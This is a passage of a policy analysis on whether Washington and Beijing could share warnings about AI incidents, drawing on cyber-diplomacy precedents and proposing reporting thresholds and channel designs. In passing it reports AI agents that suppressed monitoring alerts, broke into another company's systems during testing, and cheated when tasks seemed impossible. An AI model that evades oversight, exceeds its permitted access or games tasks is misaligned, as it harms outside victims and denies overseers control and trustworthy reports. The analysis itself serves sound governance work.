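In his suit, Bonta attacks OpenAI for withholding information, so silence is risky for a company. But he also uses what OpenAI has disclosed, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that anything sent to a foreign government may end up in an American court, and would want to remove anything about causes. The lawyer might leave in the names of accounts and servers, but would probably cut the explanation Beijing needs to believe that an incident was an accident.

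*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses under a no-blame principle. AI has no equivalent. The California suit came four months after the break-in and cannot have influenced what OpenAI disclosed in July. The suit's effect will show in how fully companies describe the next accident.

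In the imagined case, Washington would probably have sent Beijing something, because OpenAI's role would have been hard to hide. It would most likely have been a short message, sent on or after 21 July, that repeated what OpenAI had already told the public.

### Thresholds for telling another country

Gomez and colleagues have tried to work out which AI incidents need an international response. Their procedure is a series of eight tests:

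1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does it fall in an excluded area, such as military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody copy its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that officials should assess them together?
5. How severe is the harm?
6. Does stopping it require cooperation across borders?
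7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it expose a weakness that others share?

Depending on the answers, officials escalate the incident, send an alert or discard it. If the answer to the third question is "yes", they escalate at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a government must report even a single case of smallpox. They justify it by three conditions: there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

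In a test on ten real or constructed incidents, the procedure escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. It worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, and less well for harm that builds up slowly across many users.

Applied strictly, the third test would have covered OpenAI's agents before they touched Hugging Face. OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July after finding that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. Its responders had already linked the testing agents to suspicious activity on that system. A warning then would have been far more useful than one on 20 July. But the test's category is hard to apply, as the researchers' own sample shows: an incident with a misaligned agent received only an alert.

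The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, would require reports of certain loss-of-control events, but only those outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's agents were in a structured test, so the bill might not cover the incident that its sponsors cited.

Thresholds like these identify incidents that governments ought to share, but governments will not share all of them, and they are least likely to share cases of state espionage. The procedure escalated a case of state-sponsored hacking with AI, the kind of incident that rivals have been least able to discuss through a channel.

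### The case for cyber policy as a model

*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), a report for the Paris Peace Forum, argues that cyber policy is a good guide for governing dangerous uses of AI. Rice and Lindsey Curtet think AI has more in common with cyber than with aviation, chemicals or nuclear power, because both fields change quickly and rest on similar infrastructure. Cyber diplomacy also has achievements to copy. Rivals accepted that international law applies to computer networks, companies gained a say, and governments built functioning networks such as the CERTs and a 68-member initiative against ransomware. Rice and Lindsey Curtet would create new arrangements only for AI risks that existing cyber arrangements cannot deal with.

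They acknowledge that negotiations took years, rules overlapped, states faced few consequences for ignoring norms, and nobody could reliably identify attackers. The 50 people they surveyed, mostly from Europe and North America, stressed lack of trust and uneven participation.

Their argument supports an AI incident channel less than it appears to. It covers deliberate harmful use but not malfunctions, so it doesn't apply to the July break-in and wouldn't apply to most losses of control. They also count forums and networks as achievements without examining how these performed when one member suspected another. No OSCE state is publicly known to have used the contact network to confront a state it suspected.

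The report predicted that AI would change the speed and number of attacks, but not their basic nature in the short term. Seventeen months later, AI agents attacked a company that no human had chosen as a target. In a case like this, investigators have to ask whether anyone ordered the attack before they turn to the usual question of who did.

### Where AI may be easier

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so officials can know them all. The sender of a warning about a runaway system may also know where the system came from, whereas the victim of a cyberattack usually has to guess the source. This avoids a dispute over the source if the developer notices the problem in time. OpenAI did not, so the advantage is limited.

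Both governments also say they want to avoid losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from an American research institute, quotes Xi Jinping calling in 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early warning systems. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a trip to China before the May summit on which they presented loss of control as a risk for both countries. Cyber diplomats had no goal like this, because each large state wanted to keep spying on the others while stopping their attacks. Still, a government can easily say it favours control without acting on it. Their interest in avoiding loss of control will be clearer if it leads either government to reveal an embarrassing accident.

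### Where AI may be harder

Private companies own most of the evidence in both fields. But the victim of a cyberattack can examine its own network, while the best evidence about an AI accident belongs to the developer whose system caused it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes technical expertise as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. A company can brief officials voluntarily, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but what it shares then depends on what the two sides agree is useful.

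It is also unclear which officials should be told about an AI incident. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government has one institution clearly in charge of evaluating the most advanced models. It lists eight Chinese bodies with an interest, as well as emerging technical networks. An American AI official might therefore have to guess which Chinese ministry to call, whereas a CERT analyst in Lisbon can look up a counterpart in Seoul.

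The United States and China also lack agreed definitions of basic terms. Before the September talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected them to try to agree on terms such as "frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that general-purpose systems can cause many forms of harm in many settings, including types that nobody anticipated. Agreement may therefore stay difficult. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* is more hopeful because American and Chinese rules both already require quick reports of serious incidents. But the rules define those incidents differently, and the definitions would be harder to align than the deadlines.

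For AI incidents, there is also often no patch to send. In the July break-in, the agents used flaws in a commercial program. OpenAI reported the flaws to the program's maker, and a fix for them protects every customer. But the agents also tended to cheat when a task seemed impossible, and OpenAI could not send a file that would remove this tendency from another company's model. It could only describe the conditions that produced the behaviour. That description might help a Chinese laboratory avoid an accident, but might also help it build a more persistent model.

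This last problem hardly exists in cyber incidents. A power company that reports an intrusion reveals a weakness, but an AI developer that reports a loss of control may also reveal how far ahead it is. While the two countries race each other, the most dangerous incidents will often reveal the most about progress. On balance, sharing information about accidents looks easier for AI than for cyber if the accident has already crossed a border, and harder if it has not.

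### How strong the inference is

The evidence behind these forecasts is thin. The only two public cases in which a government used an agreed cyber channel to raise an operation in which it suspected, or had good reason to suspect, the other state are the election warning of 2016 and the Boyusec request of 2017. Neither produced a useful answer, but a channel that worked half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time.

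Public cases are also a biased sample. When one government privately asks another a question and gets a good answer, both may keep the exchange secret, so the public record could be too pessimistic. But governments like to announce arrests and new hotlines, which biases the record toward optimism, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

A channel's effect is also hard to measure because no one can observe the same crisis without it. Russia might have interfered more in 2016 without the American warnings, or just as much. States also tend to set up channels when their leaders want better relations, so a calm period afterwards may be due more to the leaders than to the channel.

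Some of the three limits are more certain than others. The prediction that guilty governments will deny what they did would be credible even with fewer cases to support it, because their motive is obvious and does not depend on whether AI was involved. The prediction that fear of revealing weaknesses will limit sharing is also well supported, since the United States and China have both built formal systems for handling secret flaws. The prediction that politics will close the channel is the least safe to apply to AI, because it relies mostly on China's behaviour over Taiwan and Russia's war.

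### Predictions that events could refute

These predictions run to the end of 2028, and the percentages are again judgements.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The first publicly known message about a real AI incident between Washington and Beijing concerns non-state actors, or an accident already in the news | 80% | A first case in which one government told the other about its own hidden accident |
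| Neither government tells the other about a dangerous ability of an unreleased model before the developer publishes it | 90% | One such message |
| If either accuses the other of stealing model weights, the accused denies it and the two never agree on what happened | 95% | An admission or a joint account |
| If a serious crisis over Taiwan breaks out, China postpones or cancels an AI meeting within three months | 75% | The meetings continue on schedule |
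| When a developer's system next breaks into a company in the other country, the developer contacts the victim before the governments exchange a message | 65% | The governments speak first |

The third prediction is the safest and the least informative, because almost anyone would make it. The first is a better test of the analogy. If a government volunteers an accident that nobody else knew about, then the shared fear of losing control is stronger than any motive that sustained cyber channels, and the odds in the first table are too low. Secrecy limits these tests, because outsiders cannot check the predictions against messages that never become public.

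### Design choices

The cyber record best supports small, specific duties that somebody can check. OSCE states carried out promises to name a contact and attend meetings far more fully than vague promises to share information. For AI, this means named offices, regular tests and a standard form. In a memo on putting the channel into operation, IAPS recommends a text-based template and examples of when to use it. Examples are a sensible way to begin, because the OSCE's contact network grew even though the OSCE collected over 2,000 technical terms without settling on common definitions.

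Keeping accusations out of the channel also has good support, but the rule should change for AI. Karson and Koh want no attribution in the channel. In an accident, however, the most valuable message is "this was ours", so the rule should forbid governments from blaming the other side but encourage them to acknowledge their own incidents. Governments should also be able to ask questions through the channel, and officials who receive one should be free to say they do not know yet.

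The evidence for a reply deadline is weaker, because the 2015 guidelines set one and China still gave no useful answer about Boyusec. A deadline for confirming receipt is more realistic. Civilian hosts had only a small advantage over military ones, so the choice of ministry matters less than whether its staff can reach the developers.

Most of the government-to-government proposals leave out direct contact between companies. In the July case, two companies identified the source of the attack by comparing evidence, on the same day that OpenAI found the stolen credentials. CERTs and software makers have worked this way for decades, often between hostile countries. The US and China could each publish a security contact for every leading developer and promise not to punish a company for answering a victim in the other country. This would require far less trust than a hotline, and it would have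 saved the most time in July.
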